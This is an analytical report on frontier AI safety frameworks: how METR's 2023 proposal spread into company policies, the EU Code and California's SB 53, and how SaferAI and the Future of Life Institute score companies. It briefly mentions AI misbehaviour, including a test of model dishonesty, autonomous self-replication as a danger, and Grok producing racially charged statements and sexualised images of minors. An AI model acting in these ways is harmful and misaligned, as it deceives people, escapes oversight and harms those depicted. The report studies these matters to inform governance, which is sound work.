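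Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's contains four. In April 2026 the December comparison was still the latest on METR's list of publications. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so it does not reflect the company's weaker pause commitment of February 2026.

The counts record whether an element is present, and a company can include one in very few words. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Nvidia's framework mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" and gets the same credit on halting development. The conditions for halting deployment vary just as much. xAI requires a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called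 MASK. OpenAI's framework lets the company's leadership accept whatever risk remains.

The comparison is also somewhat circular. METR drew up its list of elements in 2024 from what the first three frameworks had in common, and one of those three companies had openly followed METR's idea. Checking later documents against that list is therefore more likely to reveal METR's structure than anything they share with another tradition. The gaps in the frameworks are more informative. Nothing about the Seoul promise explains why Cohere omits capability thresholds when nine other companies include them, so the companies evidently had some choice about the outline.

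### From company policy to legal text

Wiener followed his intent bill with SB 1047 in 2024. His office used company policies as an argument for the bill, saying it required basic precautions "in line with industry-leading best practices". Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, although the company still worried about overly broad enforcement. Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, put the group's recommendations on disclosure into law, according to Wiener's office in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

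California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU AI Act sets general duties for the most capable models, and the EU Code of Practice describes one way to meet them, which includes writing a "safety and security framework". New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to SB 53, as METR explains in its guide to the four regimes. The next table shows how three elements of METR's proposal appear in a company's framework and then in the two legal texts.

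| Element | METR's proposal, 2023 | A company's framework | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Findings about capabilities that make further scaling unsafe | Anthropic: capability thresholds, each with required safeguards | Measurable risk tiers defined by capabilities, with at least one that the model has not reached | A description of how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk |
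| Halting | Readiness to pause until protections improve | Microsoft: pause development and deployment until it can reduce the risk | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | A description of how the developer reviews its safeguards when it decides on deployment or extensive internal use |
| Security of weights | Security strong enough to prevent theft | xAI: security that stops a motivated attacker without state backing | Protection at least against outside attackers without state backing and against insiders | A description of how the developer secures unreleased weights |

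Capability thresholds appear in every column, but the commitment to halt changes most. The EU Code still lets developers go ahead only if the risk is judged "acceptable". California's SB 53 requires developers only to explain how they review their safeguards before deciding whether to go ahead. It leaves any promise to pause to the company's own framework, but makes that promise enforceable once written. Legislators thus found it easier, as a rater would, to require disclosure than to impose a burdensome restriction.

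The Code's rule about a tier that the model has not reached is more specific evidence of where the Code's ideas came from than its use of the word "threshold". Anthropic's first policy had a similar rule, which required the company to define the safeguards for its fourth safety level before any of its models reached the third. METR did not mention such a rule when it summarised its five components, so the more likely source is Anthropic, or a later framework that took the idea from Anthropic.

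METR has since offered companies the outline as a template they can fill in. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which anyone may copy, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on METR's own comparison of company policies. One of its sample thresholds is reached when a model has a 50% chance of solving a hacking challenge that would take a typical expert eight hours. For chemical and biological weapons, it suggests treating a model as dangerous if it performs about as well on tests as models for which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already taken precautions. METR warns that the sample safeguards may be insufficient and that the draft may not fully meet the Code, and it offers to help developers who are considering a framework.

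### The older tradition of technical standards

Frameworks were not derived from the international standards for risk management. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared five company frameworks with documents such as ISO 31000, which covers risk management in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. The standards require an organisation to define its risks, justify its criteria and relate test results to the likelihood and severity of harm. Companies often left these steps implicit. But their frameworks had specific thresholds, triggers for testing and, in some cases, outside evaluation, which the standards mostly lacked because they were not written for frontier AI.

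This difference helps trace the sources of the EU Code, which seems to combine the two traditions. Its tiers based on model capabilities probably came from company frameworks, while ISO probably accounts for some of its material on identifying risks systematically and judging whether they are acceptable.

Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to keep thresholds but tie each one to the likelihood and severity of harm. Three of them work at SaferAI, which grades companies on similar points, so a rater's ideas can reach companies through standards as well as through its grades. The Frontier Model Forum gives companies a competing way to influence standards, because standards bodies can draw on its industry-written list of framework components.

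A standard would matter particularly in Europe, where the AI Act lets developers rely on a "harmonised standard" as an alternative to the Code. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards. If they adopted capability thresholds, the idea would become harder to change, because ISO reviews its standards every five years, while a company can revise its framework at any time.

### How much of the spread was METR's doing

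The most specific evidence for METR's influence is the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation", which its proposal used for a model's ability to obtain resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. The UK government used the same phrase a month later in its list of practices, and the coding company Magic adopted it, with METR's abbreviation, as one of the dangers in its framework. Two organizations could independently decide that a dangerous model needs stronger safeguards, but they would be unlikely to choose the same four words. Anthropic also thanked ARC Evals in particular for help with testing autonomous capabilities.

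The frameworks' general structure is weaker evidence of METR's influence. Biosafety levels already matched stricter precautions to more dangerous organisms, and Anthropic said it had borrowed from them. Google DeepMind and Magic cite RAND, an American research institute, as the source of their levels or measures for securing model weights. A company might well have arrived at thresholds and matching safeguards without METR, though perhaps later.

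Government pressure is a rival explanation for the spread. Britain was asking for safety policies in the same month that METR published its proposal, and the UK government says 27 countries agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds. The deadline governments set best explains when many of the later frameworks appeared. It explains their contents less well, because IBM, Samsung and Cohere answered the same call with quite different texts. Most plausibly, government pressure got companies to publish something, while METR and the first few companies provided a model for what to write.

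Companies also influenced the texts that now bind them. Britain consulted them on its list of practices and negotiated the Seoul promise with them. Independent experts drafted the EU Code, but developers could comment on the drafts. Amodei had told the Bletchley summit that policies like Anthropic's were a "prototype" for regulation and that governments should take the best elements from each. A company has good reason to want a law based on its existing practice, since it would have to change little and its rivals may have to change more. Wording that passed from METR to a company and then into law may have survived partly because the company found it acceptable.

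Legislators who base laws on company practice can also copy its omissions. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often did not explain why they had set a threshold at a particular level. SB 53's clause on thresholds requires developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but not to show that the level is low enough.

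## How a framework is turned into a score

Raters, like legislators, can easily check whether a framework contains a capability threshold, but find it much harder to judge whether the company has set it low enough. Grading methods differ mainly in how far graders go beyond the easy check and how much they rely on their own judgement when they do.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) relies heavily on expert judgement, though its authors did not grade any company with it. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI split the task into 65 narrower questions and gave each company a percentage. The figures below come from the 2026 revision of their study. The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to give letter grades for the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index.

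| | Alaga and colleagues | SaferAI | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they grade | Safety frameworks | Twelve safety frameworks | Nine companies, with frameworks as one domain of six |
| Items | 7 criteria, with 21 indicators | 65 criteria in four dimensions | 37 indicators in six domains |
| Scale | Six grades, A to F | Seven steps from 0% to 100% | US letter grades, A+ to F |
| Weights | None | Fixed for each criterion; the four dimensions count equally | Each reviewer's choice within a domain; the six domains count equally |
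| Graders | Surveyed researchers, a discussion panel or auditors | Four SaferAI researchers | Seven outside experts |

### What the graders look for

The rubric has seven criteria, each with indicators, which are questions that help graders apply it. Two criteria concern effectiveness, meaning whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. The other five fall under adherence and assurance, which correspond roughly to the Seoul promise's aims that companies be accountable for safe development and suitably open with outsiders.

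Credibility is one of the two effectiveness criteria. Graders ask whether a clear causal chain leads from the company's threat scenarios, tests and safeguards to an acceptable level of risk, whether evidence supports that chain, and whether experts find it convincing. Alaga and colleagues give expert opinion less weight than evidence because experts may be biased. A framework could follow every current best practice and still score poorly on credibility if those practices were not good enough. The other criterion, robustness, concerns what happens if the company has misjudged a danger or a safeguard fails. Graders look for safety margins, overlapping measures, stress tests and regular revision. They should also consider whether the reduction in risk justifies the burden of each precaution.

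SaferAI has a checklist for each criterion of what a safety framework should contain. Stelling and colleagues measure companies against an ideal taken from older industries, so a company that scores 20% is not necessarily far behind its rivals.

Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once a model can design a new pandemic virus without human help. SaferAI's graders would give credit for the clearly defined threshold. A grader using the rubric could still fail the framework on credibility, because a much weaker model might already have helped someone cause a pandemic. The rubric comes closer to assessing whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe, but two graders using it are more likely to disagree. Alaga and colleagues concede that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and that few people could apply them credibly.

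The six domains of the Index are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The four indicators in the safety frameworks domain are SaferAI's four dimensions.

### From evidence to a mark

SaferAI's graders give each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because telling a bare mention from nothing takes more precision. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than an option ("we may consider"). Where a company can reach the same goal in two ways, it gets the higher of the two marks. For example, a company without rigorous tests of its own can earn full marks by commissioning them from outsiders.

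The criterion on describing a risk tolerance in words shows how the scale works:

- Meta gets 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each area of risk.
- xAI gets 50%. For misuse it sets a limit of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets none for losing control of a model.
- Google DeepMind gets 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those words.

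A separate criterion covers tolerances that combine severity with probability, and no company scores above 10% on it. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not state what chance of such harm it would accept.

One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions and another did it for governance, then two more reviewed all of their work. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues publish the score, the passages it is based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company that disagrees with a score can therefore dispute the specific text behind it.

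Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, including companies' answers to a 35-question survey, and sorted it into grading sheets. Outside reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in every domain within their expertise. They graded against an absolute standard and decided for themselves which indicators in a domain mattered most. This lets a reviewer respond to something that isn't on any checklist, but readers cannot trace a grade to a particular failing, the way they can with SaferAI's percentages.

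Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply their rubric. Researchers could fill in a survey independently or take part in a Delphi study, in which participants grade, meet to discuss their reasons and may then change their grades. In an audit, a third party would grade with access to confidential information and key staff. Only the audit would let graders check the framework against what happens inside the company, and it is the only method that needs the company's consent.

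### Twelve frameworks and the peer ceiling

Overall scores in SaferAI's study range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and no company reaches 50% in any dimension. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so the current scores may differ. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
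|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
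| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| **Peer ceiling** | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |
| **Gap between them, in points** | 31 | 22 | 33 | 55 | 36 |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues calculate it by combining the top marks using the usual weights. Such a company would be as careful as OpenAI in drawing out what its models can do (90%), as precise as Anthropic about how often it tests them (100%), and as detailed as G42 in setting security targets (90%).

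Some passages of the study give the overall ceiling as 51% because they use a ceiling of 28% for risk analysis and evaluation. That 28% must be too low, because OpenAI alone scores 28% in that dimension, and G42, Meta and Google DeepMind each beat OpenAI on at least one of its criteria. A company that combined these companies' best practices would therefore score higher. With a ceiling of 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the average of the four dimensions is 54%.

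A ceiling three times the median suggests that companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything, though it probably overstates how much. The ceiling uses the highest of twelve companies' marks on each criterion, so a mark that is too generous is likely to be the one used. A small company might also struggle to keep every promise that the twelve have made between them.

Even the imaginary company would have serious weaknesses, which companies could not fix by copying rivals. No company in the study scores above 10% for a process to discover kinds of danger not yet on its list, and none sets a measurable target for safeguards on a released model, such as the share of attacks they must stop.

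The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still under development. A company therefore has less excuse for lacking an internal auditor than for lacking a numerical limit on risk, which it can say nobody knows how to calculate. Seven of the twelve frameworks nevertheless score zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer is also zero.

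### Nine companies and their letters

The Future of Life Institute assigns 4.0 points for an A, 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores. The table shows the results beside SaferAI's scores.

| Company | Index score | Overall grade | Safety-framework grade | SaferAI's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 34% |
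| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | Not scored |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | Not scored |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Not scored |

OpenAI's overall grade is a C+ in one sentence of the Future of Life Institute's full report, but a C in the report's tables and the two-page scorecard. The C and all the other grades are consistent with a rule that a company receives a letter only when its score reaches that letter's full value. Under that rule, a C+ requires a score of 2.3, which OpenAI missed by 0.02 points.

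Such a small margin means little. Suppose four reviewers graded OpenAI in one domain, and one had given it a B- instead of a C. The domain average would rise by 0.7 ÷ 4, or 0.175 points, and the overall score by a sixth of that, about 0.03. OpenAI would then have a C+. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud means even less.

In the safety-framework domain, xAI scores only one step above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, although it has published a framework and they have not. The reviewers gave the two Chinese companies some credit for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams, so even this domain's grade does not depend only on a published document.

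The Index ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI does the reverse. The Index's broader scope cannot fully explain this difference, because the order also differs in the domain where the Index's reviewers worked from SaferAI's indicators. The reviewers were free to weight those indicators differently, and they may also have seen later evidence.

### How weights decide a rank

An invented example shows how much can depend on the weights. SaferAI's dimension on risk identification has three parts: covering known risks, looking for unknown ones, and modelling how a risk could lead to harm. Suppose Company A scores 30%, 0% and 40% on these parts, and Company B scores 10%, 0% and 70%. The calculation below uses two sets of weights, also invented.

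| Weights for known risks, unknown risks and modelling | Company A | Company B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 12 + 0 + 16 = 28% | 4 + 0 + 28 = 32% | Company B |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 18 + 0 + 8 = 26% | 6 + 0 + 14 = 20% | Company A |

Neither framework changed between the two rows. If the weight on unknown risks stays at 20%, Company A scores higher once known risks make up about half of the total. A rater could defend the first set of weights by arguing that any company can copy a list of risks and that modelling them is the harder task. The second set would suit a rater who thinks the main danger is that a company overlooks a whole category of risk.

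The top of SaferAI's real table is just as sensitive to the weights. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI comes from its high score for governance, which counts for a quarter of the total. If governance counted for less than about 19%, with the rest divided equally among the other dimensions, OpenAI would come first. If governance were left out, G42 would average 20% and fall behind Meta and Google DeepMind, at 23% each.

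Other comparisons don't depend on how the dimensions are weighted. OpenAI scores higher than Google DeepMind in all four dimensions, and Anthropic scores higher than Cohere in all four, so no set of weights could reverse either order. To judge whether one company's framework is better than another's, readers should therefore look for a lead in every dimension and treat companies a point or two apart as tied.

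An overall score depends on weights even when the rater doesn't set any. Alaga and colleagues list the lack of weights as a limitation of their rubric, since its seven criteria are unlikely to matter equally and a simple average of the grades would treat them as if they did. In the Index, the six domains count equally but contain different numbers of indicators. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain evenly, each of the four on safety frameworks contributes 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing contributes 1/60. The indicator on how a company governs its risks then counts two and a half times as much as the one on whether it publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models.

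### What a score is evidence of

SaferAI scores companies on their stated commitments, but a company may do more or less than it states. Even if every company kept its word, the scores would not measure whether the promised procedures were any good. A company can earn marks for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for promising outside audits and then choosing auditors who lack expertise or independence. On risk tolerance, xAI's limit begins at just over a hundred deaths, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at thousands of people killed or gravely injured. Both companies get at least half marks, because SaferAI grades whether a company describes its tolerance, not whether that tolerance is low enough.

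Stelling and colleagues reply that their criteria cover things a company ought to put in writing, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a reasonable defence of low scores but not of high ones, which a company can get with promises alone. The scores are therefore better for identifying weak frameworks than safe companies. Even a low score needs some caution, because detailed promises can create legal liability, and a careful company with cautious lawyers may make fewer of them.

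Readers also need to know how much graders agree. SaferAI's researchers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, so the final scores do not show how often two people working separately would have agreed, though the published reasoning partly makes up for this. The Index uses several reviewers who grade separately, but their individual grades are confidential. A domain score of 2.0 could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank about powerful companies, but the institute could publish the spread of grades without names.

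The survey also makes the scores harder to interpret. The five companies that answered it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, are the top five in the Index, and the four that did not answer are the bottom four. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. But answering is also one of the indicators, and it gives reviewers more evidence, so the higher scores may partly reward cooperation with the Future of Life Institute. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

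Both raters ranked the five companies they had in common in almost the same order, with only Meta and Google DeepMind swapped. Because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, this agreement shows only that outside experts reached a similar ranking from much of the same material. That provides some check on SaferAI's scoring, but not on its choice of criteria. If SaferAI had overlooked an important passage, the reviewers might never have seen it.

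The people involved also overlap slightly. Robert Trager, who joined the institute's panel for this edition, co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) with SaferAI's Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray and 26 others. Co-writing a paper with that many people is weak evidence of shared views, and the institute says it chose reviewers with no conflicts of interest.

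### Objections to the methods

Mistral, which came last in the Index, could object that the method does not suit open models. Anyone can download the weights of an open model and run it privately, after which the developer cannot monitor its users, filter its answers or withdraw it. Raters give credit for such controls. One indicator in the Index, for example, covers whether a company prevents users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards. Such retraining is very difficult to prevent once users have the weights.

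This would justify dropping or adapting some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised at Seoul, or why it failed five of the six domains. An open developer can test for dangerous abilities before a release and protect whistleblowers just as a closed one can. It also has more reason to test thoroughly, because it cannot take back a model it has released. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral.

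Another objection is that Chinese companies follow state rules instead of publishing frameworks. A rater who looks only for a published framework might therefore give a company no credit for obeying a binding law, while rewarding its American rival for a voluntary promise. The institute tries to prevent this by explaining to reviewers the relevant Chinese laws, standards and policies in each domain. One reviewer, Yi Zeng, directs a research institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing.

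The Index uses one letter grade both to compare what companies choose to do and to show how well their risks are controlled, so the result can still look unfair to readers interested in either. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud receive a D- for frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership. Readers comparing companies' choices would object to any credit for obeying a law that binds all of them. Those interested in risk control would want the law to count, but would also need to know how strictly the state enforces it.

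SaferAI scores only companies that have frameworks, so a company can avoid a low score by publishing nothing. Cohere kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework and received 8%, while Mistral did not keep the promise and has no score.

Critics could also say that the raters share one view of which risks matter. The Index gives a whole domain to existential safety, which covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, although the institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. David Krueger, one of the reviewers, initiated a well-known public statement on the danger of extinction from AI. But the panel's views vary, and one reviewer criticised the companies' own definition of dangerous capabilities as too narrow and out of touch with risks that include deaths already linked to AI. This edition also adds indicators for safety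 incidents and military use.

The existential safety domain lowers the companies' scores but barely changes their ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ in it, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. If the institute dropped the domain, most averages would rise, but only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud could change places. A critic who thinks existential risk is exaggerated can therefore dismiss the low grades more easily than the ranking.

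The charge is stronger against one of SaferAI's marks. METR notes that the frameworks of Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use and do not focus solely on catastrophic ones. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and the danger of models that act or copy themselves independently, explaining that research on how likely these harms are is still immature. SaferAI has a criterion for explaining such exclusions, yet Cohere scores no more than 10% on it. The graders may have found the explanation weak. But SaferAI says its method checks whether a company has addressed a point, not how well, so an explicit answer ought to earn more credit.

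Cohere has the highest mark of the twelve companies, 75%, on a neighbouring criterion, which covers how a company decides which risks are most severe and most likely. Its choice of risks also explains little of its low overall score. If Cohere matched OpenAI's 32% for risk identification, the highest in the study, its total would rise from 8% to 14%, still below the median.

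## What changed at the companies between one grading and the next

Readers need more than one round of grades to see whether companies respond to being graded. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its Index in nineteen months. The later editions include advice to each company, so readers can check which advice the companies followed. The latest edition on the institute's website is the Summer 2026 one.

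### Four editions of the Index

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
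| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| *Number of indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Number of reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Anthropic has led every edition, and its score has barely moved since July 2025. The seven companies graded in all of the last three editions averaged 1.40, then 1.64, then 1.47. Their net gain over the year was 0.07 points, less than a quarter of the step from a C to a C+. The average for all graded companies fell from 1.56 to 1.27 in the latest edition, but it would have been 1.39 if the institute had not added Mistral.

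Five of the six original companies received higher grades in the second edition than in the first. The institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and changed part of the panel between the two editions, so the higher grades may be due as much to the new method as to changes at the companies.

Later changes to the indicators were smaller, but they could still affect a grade. In July 2025 the governance domain had five indicators: one on company structure, one on lobbying and three on whistleblowing. By December the institute had moved lobbying to the domain on information sharing. Over the same period, OpenAI's governance grade rose from C- to C+ and Anthropic's fell from A- to B-. OpenAI had lobbied against state safety laws and Anthropic had been fairly supportive of them, so moving the lobbying indicator would by itself have helped OpenAI and hurt Anthropic in governance.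 The move also gave more prominence to whistleblowing, where OpenAI was the only company with a public policy. But OpenAI had also become a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider the public interest as well as profit, and the reviewers preferred this to an ordinary for-profit company.

DeepSeek's scores are the least stable. They rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and fell back to 0.47, although the company had no safety framework at any of these dates. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Those rules were still in force in July 2026, when DeepSeek's grade for information sharing dropped from C- to D-. Two reviewers had left by then and one had joined. The institute could show how much the change in reviewers affected the grades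 by publishing the average grades of the six who took part in both editions, without revealing individual grades.

### Three other series

SaferAI's ratings are even harder to compare over time. It scored companies out of five in October 2024 and in percentages from July 2025. TIME reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind did worse in the second round, but SaferAI had by then narrowed its ratings to the frameworks alone. The July 2025 scores were 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. In the 2026 revision of SaferAI's study, each company's score is within two points of its July 2025 score. These differences are too small to count as changes, given how much judgement goes into each score.

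Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest record. Its average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in 2025. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports about their own models, and many disclosed information they had never published before. Much of the rise therefore shows that asking developers directly can get them to disclose more. The 2025 team rewrote many of the indicators and added companies that disclose little, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the lower average does not mean that the original companies withdrew information they had published. Still, the fall counts against any claim that repeated grading steadily makes developers more open.

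AI Lab Watch could have provided a separate check on the largest developers, but Zach Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025, five months before Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment. The Future of Life Institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of the companies' safety research, but has had to add the newer papers itself.

### Whistleblowing policies

Changes in averages are weak evidence of why a company acted. Better evidence comes from cases in which a rater asked a named company for something specific and the company then did it.

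On 17 July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. It gave this as an example of how companies could improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Companies in industries where accidents can kill people commonly publish their whistleblowing policies so that outsiders can check whether staff are free to report a danger.

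Scandal did more than grading to prompt OpenAI's own policy, which the company published after journalists revealed in 2024 that it had used agreements to stop departing employees from criticising it.

Anthropic is the only one of the four that did what the institute asked. By the December 2025 edition of the Index, it had described its policy in the institute's survey and promised to release a public version soon. By June 2026 it had published the policy, which covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and protects people who report them. This sequence, including the advance notice to the institute, is consistent with the Index having influenced the company.

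Anthropic also had other reasons to publish its internal reporting policy. California's SB 53, which it endorsed in September 2025, requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks and to update them monthly on the investigation. A company that has to write such a policy anyway can publish it with little extra work. The EU Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed, also gives publication on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture. But Google DeepMind had signed the Code too and still has no public policy, so neither the Code nor the institute's request was enough to make a company publish.

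Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI instead gave the institute details in their survey answers. This may have satisfied them because it earns almost as much credit in the Index as publishing does. The institute scores the quality of each policy on 29 items, counting both survey answers and published material. Only one of those items concerns how easily people can find the policy, though a separate indicator rewards publication. Google's policy, which the public cannot read, averages 5.6 out of 10, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4.

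A company with a good policy can still treat critics badly. Meta scores 4.7 for the quality of its policy, with full marks for confidentiality and for its list of forbidden reprisals. But it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir and faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The reviewers lowered Meta's governance grade because of such cases. Every company in the Index scores zero for checking whether a whistleblower suffers reprisals after an investigation ends, and for having an outsider certify its reporting system.

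### Answers to the survey

Whether a company answers the survey is the most direct test of whether it cares about the Index, since it has no other reason to answer. Five of the eight companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai, responded for the December 2025 edition. The institute praised Anthropic and Google DeepMind for becoming more transparent by taking part.

In the same edition, the Index advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete the next survey. It sent that survey out on 20 April 2026, and Meta answered, but DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. No law requires an answer, so the Index probably had some influence on Meta. But Meta had also reorganised its leadership, and reviewers noticed that the company took the risks of advanced AI more seriously afterwards. The new managers might have answered without the Index's advice.

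Meta's score improved from 1.10 to 1.32, and it rose from sixth place to fourth. It would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it, both fell below 0.9. Its higher rank is therefore not evidence that it was rewarded for cooperating.

xAI had answered earlier surveys but did not answer in 2026, and its overall grade dropped from D to F. The missing answers can explain only a little of this directly. If reviewers weight the indicators evenly, a company that goes from full marks to none for taking part loses about 0.07 points overall. xAI lost 0.52. Its largest falls were in governance and information sharing, where survey answers can fill gaps in the public record. On whistleblowing, however, the institute went on using the answers xAI had given the year before. Reviewers also condemned the mass production of sexualised images with xAI's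 Grok, including images of minors, but xAI already had an F for current harms and could not go lower in that domain.

Mistral, graded for the first time, did not answer either. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that "we reached out many, many times", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral commented only after it came last, telling AFP that the method did not suit its approach to developing models. The bad publicity prompted a reply, but the company has so far not produced a framework.

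Some of the answers reflected badly on the companies. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It also disclosed that staff had been using a model widely inside the company for some time before external testers finished their work. Reviewers concluded that OpenAI had largely not examined the risks of that internal use. Outsiders could not have learned this from the company's framework, so the survey can be useful even when it changes nothing at the company.

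### New frameworks at xAI and Meta

On 17 July 2025 the institute advised xAI to bring its draft safety framework up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. xAI published a final version on 20 August.

xAI published the final version soon after the institute's advice appeared, but it already had other reasons to do so. It had promised to revise the February draft within three months and was late. The EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. The company may have been close to finishing the document when the advice appeared. The final version did not improve xAI's grade for safety frameworks, which stayed at D+ in December because the reviewers found that the document set numerical thresholds without explaining what the company would do if a model crossed them. They made the same criticism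 in July 2026 and lowered the grade to D.

xAI has made another disclosure that the Index rewards. It publishes the system prompts that guide Grok, which most of its rivals keep secret. It began after two unauthorised changes to the prompts in 2025, one of which led Grok to make racially charged statements. As with OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, an embarrassing incident is a better explanation than a grade.

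Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework on 14 July 2025, three days before the institute's summer edition. The institute listed the framework as progress in its December edition, but the advice in the summer edition cannot have prompted it.

Meta's next revision is more likely to have been influenced by the grading. In December 2025 the institute asked the company for empowered oversight bodies and clearer authority over decisions on safeguards. On 7 April 2026 Meta published the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, under which the Chief AI Officer approves each deployment and a Director of Alignment and Risk does the assessments. This makes it clearer who decides, as the institute had asked. But the officer who approves a release also oversees the evaluations that the approval depends on, and the reviewers noted that the board has no power over deployment decisions. SB 53 could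 again explain the change instead, because its disclosure rules cover such decisions.

### Which advice the companies followed

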